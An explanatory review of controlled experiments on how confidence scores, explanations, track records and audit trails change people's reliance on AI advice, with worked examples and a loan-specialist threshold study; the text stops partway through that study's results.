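# How confidence indicators, explanations and audit trails change workers' reliance on AI: what controlled studies have found

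## What reliance on AI means and how experiments measure it

Many AI tools used at work give advice and leave the decision to a person. A model scores a loan application, and a loan officer approves or declines it. A vision system flags a part as defective, and an inspector decides whether to scrap it. This arrangement helps only if the person accepts the good outputs and catches the bad ones. Companies add confidence scores, explanations and records of what the AI did to help people do this. Researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether these features change what people do.

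*Reliance* is whether a person accepts, adjusts or rejects an AI output. An *override* is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. *Over-reliance* means accepting advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right when one's own answer is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It is not a midpoint between over-reliance and under-reliance, because the same person can over-rely in some decisions and under-rely in others.

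One source of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated suggestions without adequate scrutiny. It leads to errors of commission, where a person adopts a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for errors of commission among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. They abandoned a previously correct assessment after wrong AI guidance at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. People can also over-rely on AI because they lack the knowledge to see that its advice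 is wrong, even when they check it carefully.

### Why a trust survey cannot stand in for behaviour

*Trust* is what a person believes about the AI. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by asking how far people agree with "I think I can trust the AI". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on the AI. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the adviser's plan is the best available.

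Studies that measured both trust and reliance have found them only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire answers and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. One student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI "hallucinates and makes mistakes", but that nobody judges you for asking it, "so I use it way more than I probably should". *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recounts a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy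 nor their reliance.

An experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) shows that surveys of trust can miss changes in how people use AI advice. About 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with the help of an AI's prediction. Half saw only the prediction, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlights and 4.40 with them. But when participants had started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 29.6% of cases without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a borderline result (p = 0.05).

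In that experiment, participants with higher trust scores accepted more of the right advice and more of the wrong advice, so trust scores are a poor measure of how well people judge advice. Researchers use the term *trust calibration* for the match between a person's trust in an AI and how reliable it is. Calibration is a sensible goal, but it concerns only what a person believes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out that appropriate reliance also depends on whether the person's action fits the risk of the task.

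### Confidence indicators and explanations

A *confidence indicator* is any display of how likely an AI output is to be right: a percentage, a band, a colour, or a verbal hedge such as "probably". Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches accuracy, so that outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a company checks 300 outputs from each of two tools, 100 at each level of stated confidence:

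| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy, calibrated tool | Actual accuracy, overconfident tool |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 48% |
| 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |

A worker who accepts everything marked 95% without checking lets through 5 errors in 100 with the calibrated tool and 22 with the overconfident one. But calibration alone is not enough. A tool that is right in 80% of cases could mark every output "80%", which would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the worker find the 20% that are wrong. A useful indicator also has to give higher figures to correct outputs than to wrong ones. Only experiments can show whether people then act on accurate percentages or resist misleading ones.

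An *explanation* is information about why the AI gave an output, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of factors or a written rationale. Unlike a percentage alone, it gives the worker something to check against the case. It can also simply make the output look more credible.

### Action logs, source links and reliance records

An *audit trail* is a stored record of how an output or decision came about. The term covers several kinds of record, which could affect people in quite different ways. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, pays suppliers' invoices. Its *action log* lists the steps it took, such as opening the invoice, looking up the purchase order and comparing the amounts. *Source links* connect a claim in the output, such as "the contract allows payment within 60 days", to the clause that supports it. A *reliance record* tracks the employee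 who signs off the payments. It might show that she approved 48 of the last 50 without changes, and her manager can read it.

Action logs and source links let the employee check the output if she reads them. She may open the contract and find that the clause covers a different supplier. If she does not open it, she sees only that a link exists and may take this for a sign of quality. Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they provide weak support.

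A reliance record gives the employee no new information about the invoice. It could change her behaviour only because someone else may check her, and wanting to look competent may make her rely on the AI more or less, whether or not its advice is right. Evidence about action logs therefore does not apply to reliance records, even when the same software stores both.

### Advice at once, or after a first answer

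Most experiments use one of two designs, which Schoeffer and colleagues call concurrent and sequential, following *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). In the concurrent design, participants see the case and the AI's recommendation together and make one decision. In the sequential, or two-stage, design, they answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical sequential trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features it highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made a new prediction and rated their confidence again.

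If a worker agrees with a wrong recommendation in a concurrent design, researchers can't tell whether the AI misled the worker or the worker would have made the same mistake alone. The two-stage, or sequential, design separates these cases by recording the worker's answer before showing the AI's. It also allows researchers to compute the *switch rate*, the share of disagreements in which a person drops an initial answer for the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to collect people's own predictions. They let researchers calculate, as a benchmark, how well the best possible combination of human and AI information would have done. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used a sequential design and four a concurrent one, so some used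 both.

Tejeda and colleagues point out that researchers usually ask participants for their own decision before showing them the AI's answer, although people at work often make no such decision. Schemmer and colleagues warn that participants who have already worked through a case may anchor on their own answer, and that this may reduce over-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and the AI, and found that the more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). Studies that ask for a first answer may therefore find less over-reliance than would occur in workplaces where people see the AI's answer from the start.

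Tejeda and colleagues avoided this problem by building a statistical model that infers reliance without asking for a first answer. A *field experiment*, a randomised study of people doing real work in its usual setting, can also avoid it by comparing staff who get a display with staff who do not. That comparison shows whether results improved on average, but not which individual decisions the AI changed.

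### A worked example with 100 cases

The amount of reliance is a poor measure of its quality, as an example with invented numbers shows. A worker and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI gets 80 right, and the worker gets 70 right without its help. The worker's company tries two displays, A and B, and records how often the worker switches to the AI's answer with each.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Switches with display A | Switches with display B |
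|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | none | none |
| Only the AI | 24 | 12 | 17 |
| Only the worker | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Neither | 6 | none | none |
| Total switches | | 19 | 19 |
| Correct final answers | | 75 | 85 |

In a yes-or-no task, the worker and the AI give the same answer when both are wrong, so they disagree only in the 24 cases where the AI alone is right and the 14 where the worker alone is right, 38 in total. The example assumes that the worker never changes an answer that the AI confirms. With display A, the worker ends with 75 right answers, made up of 56 that both got right, 12 where the worker switched to the AI's right answer, and 7 where the worker kept their own right answer. With display B, the total is 56 + 17 + 12 = 85.

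The worker switches answers 19 times with each display, and the final answers match the AI's in 81 cases both times. Agreement with the AI therefore cannot show which display is better. The worker gets 75 answers right with display A and 85 with display B, while copying the AI every time would give 80. Depending on which cases the worker switched on, 19 switches could have produced anywhere from 61 to 89 correct answers.

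With Display A, the worker improves from 70 to 75, but only because the AI is the better judge. The worker switches in half the disagreements whether the AI is right or wrong, so a coin toss would do as well. A company that only compared results with and without the AI could mistake this for a success. For yes-or-no tasks with an AI that beats chance, Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a person who follows right and wrong recommendations at the same rate cannot, on average, do better than the AI alone.

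Real data also show that people can often agree with an AI without reliably making better decisions. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies in *Under what influence*. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans had a strong tendency to keep their own wrong answers when the AI was right.

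### Measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates, one for each kind of disagreement:

- *Relative AI reliance* = switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Applied to the example, they separate the displays at once:

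| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 19 of 38 (50%) | 19 of 38 (50%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 24 (50%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 14 (50%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 85% |

Schemmer and colleagues also set a standard for appropriate reliance that is stricter than the everyday sense of the term. The person with the AI must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. To outperform the AI alone, workers must correct more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting right advice. The worker with display A corrects 7 errors but introduces 12, while display B reverses those numbers and so meets the standard. The hotel-review participants did not meet it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance and left relative self-reliance roughly unchanged (71.9% without them, 69.5% with them), but final accuracy was 56.3%,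 not significantly above what participants managed alone. The task was hard, since people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews.

These rates leave out all cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. An older convention includes them and treats every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Under that convention, the worker over-relies in 13 of the AI's 20 errors (65%) with display A and 8 of 20 (40%) with display B. Schemmer and colleagues would count 7 of 14 (50%) and 2 of 14 (14%). Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so readers comparing over-reliance figures across papers need to check the denominator.

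It also matters whether researchers report reliance on right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

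Perfect scores on measures of reliance do not guarantee good decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of two people who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both follow the AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. With its help, one improves from 80% accuracy to 82%, and the other from 50% to 55%. Studies should therefore report final accuracy alongside any measure of reliance, and also how serious the mistakes are when one kind is much worse than another.

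Much advice at work is a number, which people adjust rather than accept or reject outright. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is the distance from the first to the final estimate divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. A planner who expects to sell 40 units, sees a forecast of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 in research on advice, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. Like the switch rate, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether people were right to change their answers.

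Researchers can test the quality of such adjustments by planting errors. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants from their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores, three of which were 40% too low. They measured reliance as the distance between a participant's rating and the score, which doesn't require a first answer. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but participants who had them stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't.

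## Confidence percentages that are accurate or misleading

Even an accurate confidence percentage may not improve decisions. People may ignore it, or they may act on it but decide no better because their own judgement is just as weak in the cases where the AI is unsure. The second problem occurred in an early experiment.

### Better-calibrated reliance without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether people in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with the percentage of people with each attribute who earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more.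 For each of these, they made their own prediction, saw information from the AI, and then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's.

Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was correct on similar individuals. The researchers checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so participants saw a larger share of uncertain cases than in a random sample.

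People who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often than people without scores when confidence was above 80%. Between 60% and 80% the scores made little difference, and below 60% they seemed to make people switch less. People without scores switched at about the same rate at every level. Zhang and colleagues call this improved trust calibration, although they measured switching, which is a form of reliance. The pattern held even when participants could not see the AI's prediction before handing a case over to it.

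Seeing the scores did not significantly improve people's final accuracy. Participants alone were right in 65% of cases and the AI in 75%. The experiment was small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain. But Zhang and colleagues found a plausible reason in their data. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. People seldom disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, so their greater willingness to switch to its answer changed few decisions. When its confidence was low, they relied on their own answers, which were no better than the AI's.

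### When a score can improve decisions

In any yes-or-no task, a difference in accuracy between a person and an AI comes only from the cases where they disagree. So if the AI is more accurate than the person at a given confidence level, it is right in most of their disagreements at that level. A person with nothing else to go on should follow the AI in those cases, even if its confidence score is only 55%.

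In a hypothetical example, an AI judges 100 cases, 60 with high confidence and 40 with low confidence. Two workers would each get 67 cases right on their own, but not the same 67. Both follow the AI when its confidence is high and their own judgment when it is low.

| Right answers | 60 high-confidence cases | 40 low-confidence cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| First worker alone | 45 | 22 | 67 |
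| Second worker alone | 39 | 28 | 67 |
| First worker using the rule | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Second worker using the rule | 54 | 28 | 82 |

The second worker beats the AI because she is better than it in the cases where it is unsure. Perhaps she has spoken to the applicants whose incomes look odd on paper. The first worker has no such advantage, so although he does better with the score than without any AI, he would do better still by copying the AI every time. Using the score to decide when to rely on their own judgment works better than copying the AI only if workers know something in those cases that the AI does not.

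Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage. They gave some participants an AI that had no access to marital status, the most informative attribute, and told them so. This did not significantly change how often participants followed the AI. But losing the attribute had lowered the AI's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants very little advantage. In a follow-up, nine more participants saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction instead of a score. The chart had no measurable effect on how often they switched or how accurate they were, but nine participants are too few to rule out an effect.

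### Logic puzzles with accurate and misleading labels

Zhang and colleagues used scores that matched the AI's accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of confidence ratings that did not match accuracy. They had 184 adults solve 20 logic puzzles online, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change theirs. The researchers used words rather than percentages because people disagree about whether a figure such as 75% is high or medium.

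The AI was a script. It gave the right answer to ten puzzles and the wrong answer to the other ten. That made it much better than the participants, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% alone, and guessing would have given 20%. The researchers then paired each answer with a label:

| | AI's answer is right | AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Calibrated | Miscalibrated (overconfident) |
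| Low confidence | Miscalibrated (underconfident) | Calibrated |

Of the 20 puzzles, eight had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones, and five had the moderate label, which made the AI more believable. Every participant saw all the puzzles in the same order.

With calibrated labels, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers (95% confidence interval 18 to 23). With miscalibrated labels, it rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance. Fregosi and colleagues also computed two ratios of harmful to beneficial responses. When the AI was wrong, the ratio compares people who dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one with people who kept the right answer. When the AI was right, it compares people who kept a wrong answer with people who switched to the right one. A ratio above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

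| AI's advice | Label | Harmful response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Low confidence | Drops a right answer | 0.14 |
| Wrong | High confidence | Drops a right answer | 0.46 |
| Right | High confidence | Keeps a wrong answer | about 0.5 |
| Right | Low confidence | Keeps a wrong answer | about 6 |

High-confidence labels made wrong advice more persuasive, but low-confidence labels on right advice had a larger effect. People who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when the AI's right answer was labeled low-confidence. Participants in this experiment had few right answers to lose and much to gain from good advice, so under-reliance did a lot of harm. Among skilled staff who usually get cases right on their own, wrong advice labeled high-confidence could easily do more harm.

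Fregosi and colleagues report an appropriate reliance rate of 0.47 with calibrated labels and 0.25 with miscalibrated ones. Their measure is broader than the rates Schemmer and colleagues proposed, because it also counts cases where the person and the AI agree and the person's confidence moves in the right direction.

Participants also rated how useful each piece of advice was, from 1 to 4, and gave higher ratings to advice labelled with higher confidence. The averages were 2.48 for high, 2.24 for moderate and 1.87 for low. The accuracy of the labels mattered much less, with averages of 2.21 for calibrated advice and 2.09 for miscalibrated advice. The paper interprets this smaller gap as a sign that people sensed something wrong with the misleading labels without being told. But since high labels raised ratings, a slightly different mix of high and low labels in the two sets of puzzles could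 also produce a gap that small.

The 20-point gain compares puzzles where the AI's confidence label happened to be accurate with puzzles where it happened to mislead. All participants worked with the same poorly calibrated AI, whose high and low labels fitted its answers in 8 cases out of 15, little better than a coin toss. The comparison shows that people took the labels largely at face value, which helped them in the first set and lost them most of the benefit of the advice in the second. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the gain, as the authors acknowledge.

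### Whether people notice a biased score

A real tool is more likely to be consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. Another pair of online experiments, with 252 participants, tested whether people notice such a bias and what they do when told about it. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They got 65% right alone, and the AI was right 70% of the time in every group. The groups differed only in the average confidence score they saw from the AI, which was 60% in the first group, 70% in the second (matching the AI's accuracy) and 80% in the third.

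In the first experiment, participants received no feedback on their answers. Most had difficulty telling whether the scores were too high, too low or accurate, and they tended to assume the scores were accurate. Scores inflated by ten points led people to accept more wrong advice, and scores deflated by ten points led them to reject more correct advice. Both biases reduced the benefit of having the AI.

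In the second experiment, participants first read a notice explaining, with an example, whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then did ten practice photographs with feedback on each. Most people now recognised the bias, and those with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice than their counterparts in the first experiment. But they also failed to take up right advice more often (80% of the time, compared with 73%). The two changes cancelled out, so their accuracy rose by 8 points over their unaided answers, no more than it had for people who received no warning. In the group with the well-calibrated AI, it rose by 12.5 points.

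The warning made people trust the AI less as a whole, even though its predictions were exactly as accurate as those in the well-calibrated group. They did not use the warning to correct the scores, for example by reading 80% as 70%. A disclaimer that an AI "may be overconfident" could therefore lead people to accept fewer wrong predictions but reject more correct ones, without reducing the total number of errors.

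### Learning to correct a score from feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether experience alone teaches people to correct for a biased confidence score. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move on a screen for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score, and judged whether the AI was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 trials, participants immediately learned whether they had judged correctly.

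The AI was right half the time in all four groups, which differed only in how its confidence scores related to its accuracy. In the standard group, the best policy was to believe the AI whenever its score was above 50%. The best cut-off was 75% in the overconfident group and 25% in the underconfident group. In the last group, the scores were reversed, so that low scores went with right answers.

| Scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
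|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw overconfident scores at first believed the AI in 62% of the cases where it was wrong, but by the end this had fallen to 19%. Within 50 trials, people who saw consistently inflated or deflated scores did as well as people who saw standard scores.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which each person translates the displayed score into a belief about how likely the AI is to be right. The translation works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On this scale 50% is 0, 80% is about 1.39 and 20% is about −1.39. The model has two quantities for each person:

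- *Baseline trust* (b) raises or lowers the belief by the same amount at every score.
- *Confidence sensitivity* (w) sets how strongly the belief responds to the score. At zero the person ignores the score, and below zero the person reads a high score as a bad sign.

The belief, in log-odds, is b + w × the log-odds of the displayed score. After each trial, the person compares it with what happened. The prediction error is 1 minus the believed probability if the AI was right, and 0 minus the believed probability if it was wrong. Both quantities then move:

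- new b = old b + learning rate × prediction error
- new w = old w + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of the score

The learning rates differ for b and w, and also depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

By the model's estimate, the average participant started with baseline trust b = 0.60 and sensitivity w = 0.69. When the AI shows a confidence score of 80%, the participant's belief that it is right is therefore 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56 in log-odds, or about 83%. If the AI is then wrong, the prediction error is −0.83. In the overconfident group, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls to 0.22 and w to 0.63. After this single trial, the participant takes a score of 80% to mean about 75%.

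Over 50 trials, baseline trust in the overconfident group fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to nearly 3. People became more sceptical of the AI in general and more attentive to differences between its scores. By then they treated a score of 60% as roughly a one-in-three chance that the AI was right. In the underconfident group, baseline trust rose to 2.5. Confident mistakes moved baseline trust more than correct answers did when the AI was overconfident, while correct answers moved it more when the AI was underconfident.

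Reversed scores were much harder to correct for. At the end, 44% of people in that group were still right in no more than 60% of trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Everyone had started out believing that higher confidence means higher accuracy. People only have to adjust that belief to correct for inflated scores, but they have to reverse it to correct for reversed ones. Those who managed to do so ended with a sensitivity of −2.15. The rest ended at almost zero, so they had stopped believing the scores but had not worked out that they could read them backwards. According to the fitted learning rates, successful learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the others after a wrong AI answer.

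These results seem to contradict the city-photo experiments, where people who knew about a bias still gained less from the AI. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Participants in the dots task had no judgement of their own to fall back on, so they could earn something only by working out what the score meant, whereas those judging photographs could trust the AI less and keep their first answer. Li and Steyvers also made the scores unusually easy to learn from, because they separated right from wrong answers so well that someone who interpreted them perfectly could have been right 97% of the time.

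Feedback at work is also rarely so prompt. A loan officer may wait a year or more to find out that a borrower has defaulted, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. When a score has no stable relationship with accuracy, as with the labels in the logic-puzzle experiment, the best a person can learn from experience is to ignore it.

### Scores adjusted to the way people read probabilities

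If misleading scores do harm, correcting them should help, and for many models a simple statistical step can make the stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether this correction changes how people act. They recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, 150 for a task about rain and 175 for a task about loans. In the rain task, participants saw a forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they read an application and rated how likely they were to approve it, then saw the AI's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay and could revise their rating. After each of 20 cases, participants learned what had happened.

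Calibration reduced the average gap between stated and actual probability from about 9 points to 1 in the rain task, and from about 6 to 1 in the loan task, but it made almost no difference to people's decisions. The correlation between their ratings and the forecasts rose marginally in one task and fell slightly in the other. One reason may be that the original model's errors were already small, whereas the other researchers had scripted their AIs to mislead.

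Nizri and colleagues then changed the scores again, using prospect theory from behavioural economics, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. They exaggerated the scores to cancel out this tendency, so a true probability of 80% is shown as about 94%, and a true 20% as about 13%. This raised the correlation between decisions and forecasts significantly above the level reached with calibrated scores in both tasks. Trust ratings did not change.

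This doesn't show that decisions improved, because the researchers measured how closely people followed the model, not how often they were right. A display that shows 94% for forecasts that come true 80% of the time is overconfident. Exaggeration can help if the AI is more accurate than its users and they give its advice too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstated confidence raised people's accuracy. But exaggeration also makes wrong advice harder to resist, and a worker who discovers it would have good reason to doubt every later score.

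### Track records, kinds of uncertainty and explanations

Researchers have also tested alternatives to confidence scores. The simplest is the AI's overall accuracy, which vendors often quote. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. An overall figure can't show which outputs to doubt, just as a tool that marks every output "80%" can't.

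Showing participants how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. A confidence score comes from the same model that made the prediction, so a flaw in the model can distort both. A record of past results compares predictions with actual outcomes, so it can reveal types of cases where the model is often wrong despite high confidence. Participants did not report understanding the AI any better, even though their decisions improved, which is another reason not to judge such displays by questionnaire.

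Gurney and colleagues draw lessons for physicians, but the experiment does not seem to have been medical. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) appears to be its original report, and describes 40 predictions about individuals, made with an AI that was 80% accurate, and a bonus that depended on the number of correct decisions. A hospital would also need enough past cases with known outcomes to say anything reliable about "similar" patients, and it would have the fewest for rare conditions.

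A score can also leave out why the AI is uncertain. The outcome may be partly random, so that no amount of data would allow a precise prediction, or the model may have seen too few similar cases. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) compared these two kinds of uncertainty in an experiment where 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. People shown either kind relied on the AI less than people shown no uncertainty information. Information about randomness in the data reduced reliance more than information about gaps in the model's knowledge.

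Participants reacted more strongly to uncertainty caused by randomness in costs than to uncertainty caused by the model having seen too few similar cases, which is close to the opposite of what would help. A person can't predict random costs any better than the AI and so has little reason to depart from its estimate, but a person with relevant experience may well know more than a model that has seen too few similar cases. Both uncertainty displays slightly increased participants' satisfaction with the system.

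Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, set confidence against explanations. They reanalysed two earlier experiments in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. All of them saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw how much each of the applicant's attributes had counted towards the prediction, while others saw a rule or a summary of how the model decides. When the AI was right, the regression gives these chances that the participant was right too:

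| | Rule or summary of the model | Attributes that counted in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High confidence | 73% | 81% |

Confidence made a larger difference than the type of explanation. But Cau and Spano compared different cases at high and low confidence, rather than varying the score shown for the same case. The high-confidence cases were probably easier, as they were for Zhang and colleagues' participants, and some people would have got them right without any score. Since everyone saw the confidence figure, the analysis can't separate the effect of displaying it from the effect of an easy case. Cau and Spano did assign explanations at random, so the smaller difference between the columns is better evidence of cause and effect.

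Cau and Spano found that when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the effect of explanations depended on a person's *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Details about the individual case made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the AI's error, but made people with a high need more likely to copy it. Perhaps people with a high need were better at finding reasons why the AI might be right. This result is based on only 133 decisions and is just statistically significant (p = 0.041), so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a tool around it.

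With all these displays, the worker has to decide how much confidence is enough. A simple threshold signal fixes that level in advance. When a language model hedges in words, the worker also has to interpret how much confidence the hedge expresses.

### Who took part and what they stood to lose

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working online for small sums. The table shows how much money each decision was worth to them, on top of any fixed payment.

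| Experiment | Participants | Gain for a right decision | Loss for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72 Mechanical Turk workers | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| Fregosi and colleagues | 184 adult volunteers | None reported | None reported |
| City photographs | 252 people on Prolific, a recruitment site for research | None reported | None reported |
| Li and Steyvers | 200 people on Prolific | 1 cent | None |
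| Nizri and colleagues, rain | 150 Mechanical Turk workers | None | None |
| Nizri and colleagues, loans | 175 Mechanical Turk workers | Up to 10 cents | Up to 10 cents |
| Cau and Spano, loans | 146 people on Prolific | 12 pence | None reported |

A company hopes its staff will spend extra time on cases that the AI marks as uncertain. Participants had little reason to spend several minutes on such a case, because they could lose at most ten cents on a single decision. They also didn't have to justify rejecting the AI's advice, whereas an employee may have to explain an override to a manager.

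The participants' lack of expertise matters more. None of the experiments in the table recruited people for their knowledge of the task, and people need such knowledge to use a confidence score to improve on the AI's own decisions. An experienced underwriter might gain more from an accurate score than these participants did, because she can draw on her own knowledge when the AI is unsure. But she might also trust her own judgement so much that the score never changes her mind.

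## Loan specialists shown an exact score or a simple threshold signal

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether loan specialists decide better with an AI's exact estimate of repayment or with a yes-or-no signal for whether the estimate is above a fixed threshold. The participants were 149 US loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years in the field, whereas the online participants in the confidence experiments had no special knowledge of their tasks.

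### Five versions of the AI's help

Each specialist judged 60 simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international consumer lender. Each application listed the size of the loan, the yearly repayment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and months in their current job. The specialist estimated the chance that the applicant would pay on time, then approved or denied the loan. Home Credit had recorded the true outcomes, so the researchers could mark every decision right or wrong.

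The researchers trained an AI model on Home Credit's data to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. After ten practice cases without AI, the specialists judged ten cases in each of five conditions, in random order:

- no AI
- the exact score, from 0 to 100
- a "Yes" or "No" for whether the score was above 30%
- the same signal with a threshold of 50%
- the same signal with a threshold of 70%

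Participants received a fixed payment of $16 to $40, plus $0.10 for each correct decision. Before the task, the researchers told participants what share of applicants repay, how well the AI performs, and that it had access to everything in the application.

Dreyfuss and Hoong expected the 50% threshold to work best. Their theory puts the best threshold close to the break-even score, at which someone who knew only the score would be indifferent between approving and denying the loan. If a lender gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when one defaults, it breaks even when p × G = (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability of repayment, so p = L ÷ (L + G). In the experiment, correct approvals and correct denials earned the same bonus, so the break-even score was 50%. For a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, the best threshold would be close to 80%.

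### What the specialists got right

| Condition | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Exact score | 70% |
| Signal at 30% | 69% |
| Signal at 50% | 74% |
| Signal at 70% | 67% |
| *For comparison: approving everyone* | 66% |
| *For comparison: approving whenever the score is above 50%* | 82% |

With the 50% signal, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the exact score and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. They took 42.6 seconds per application, about 7% less than with the exact score. The exact score was not significantly better than no AI.

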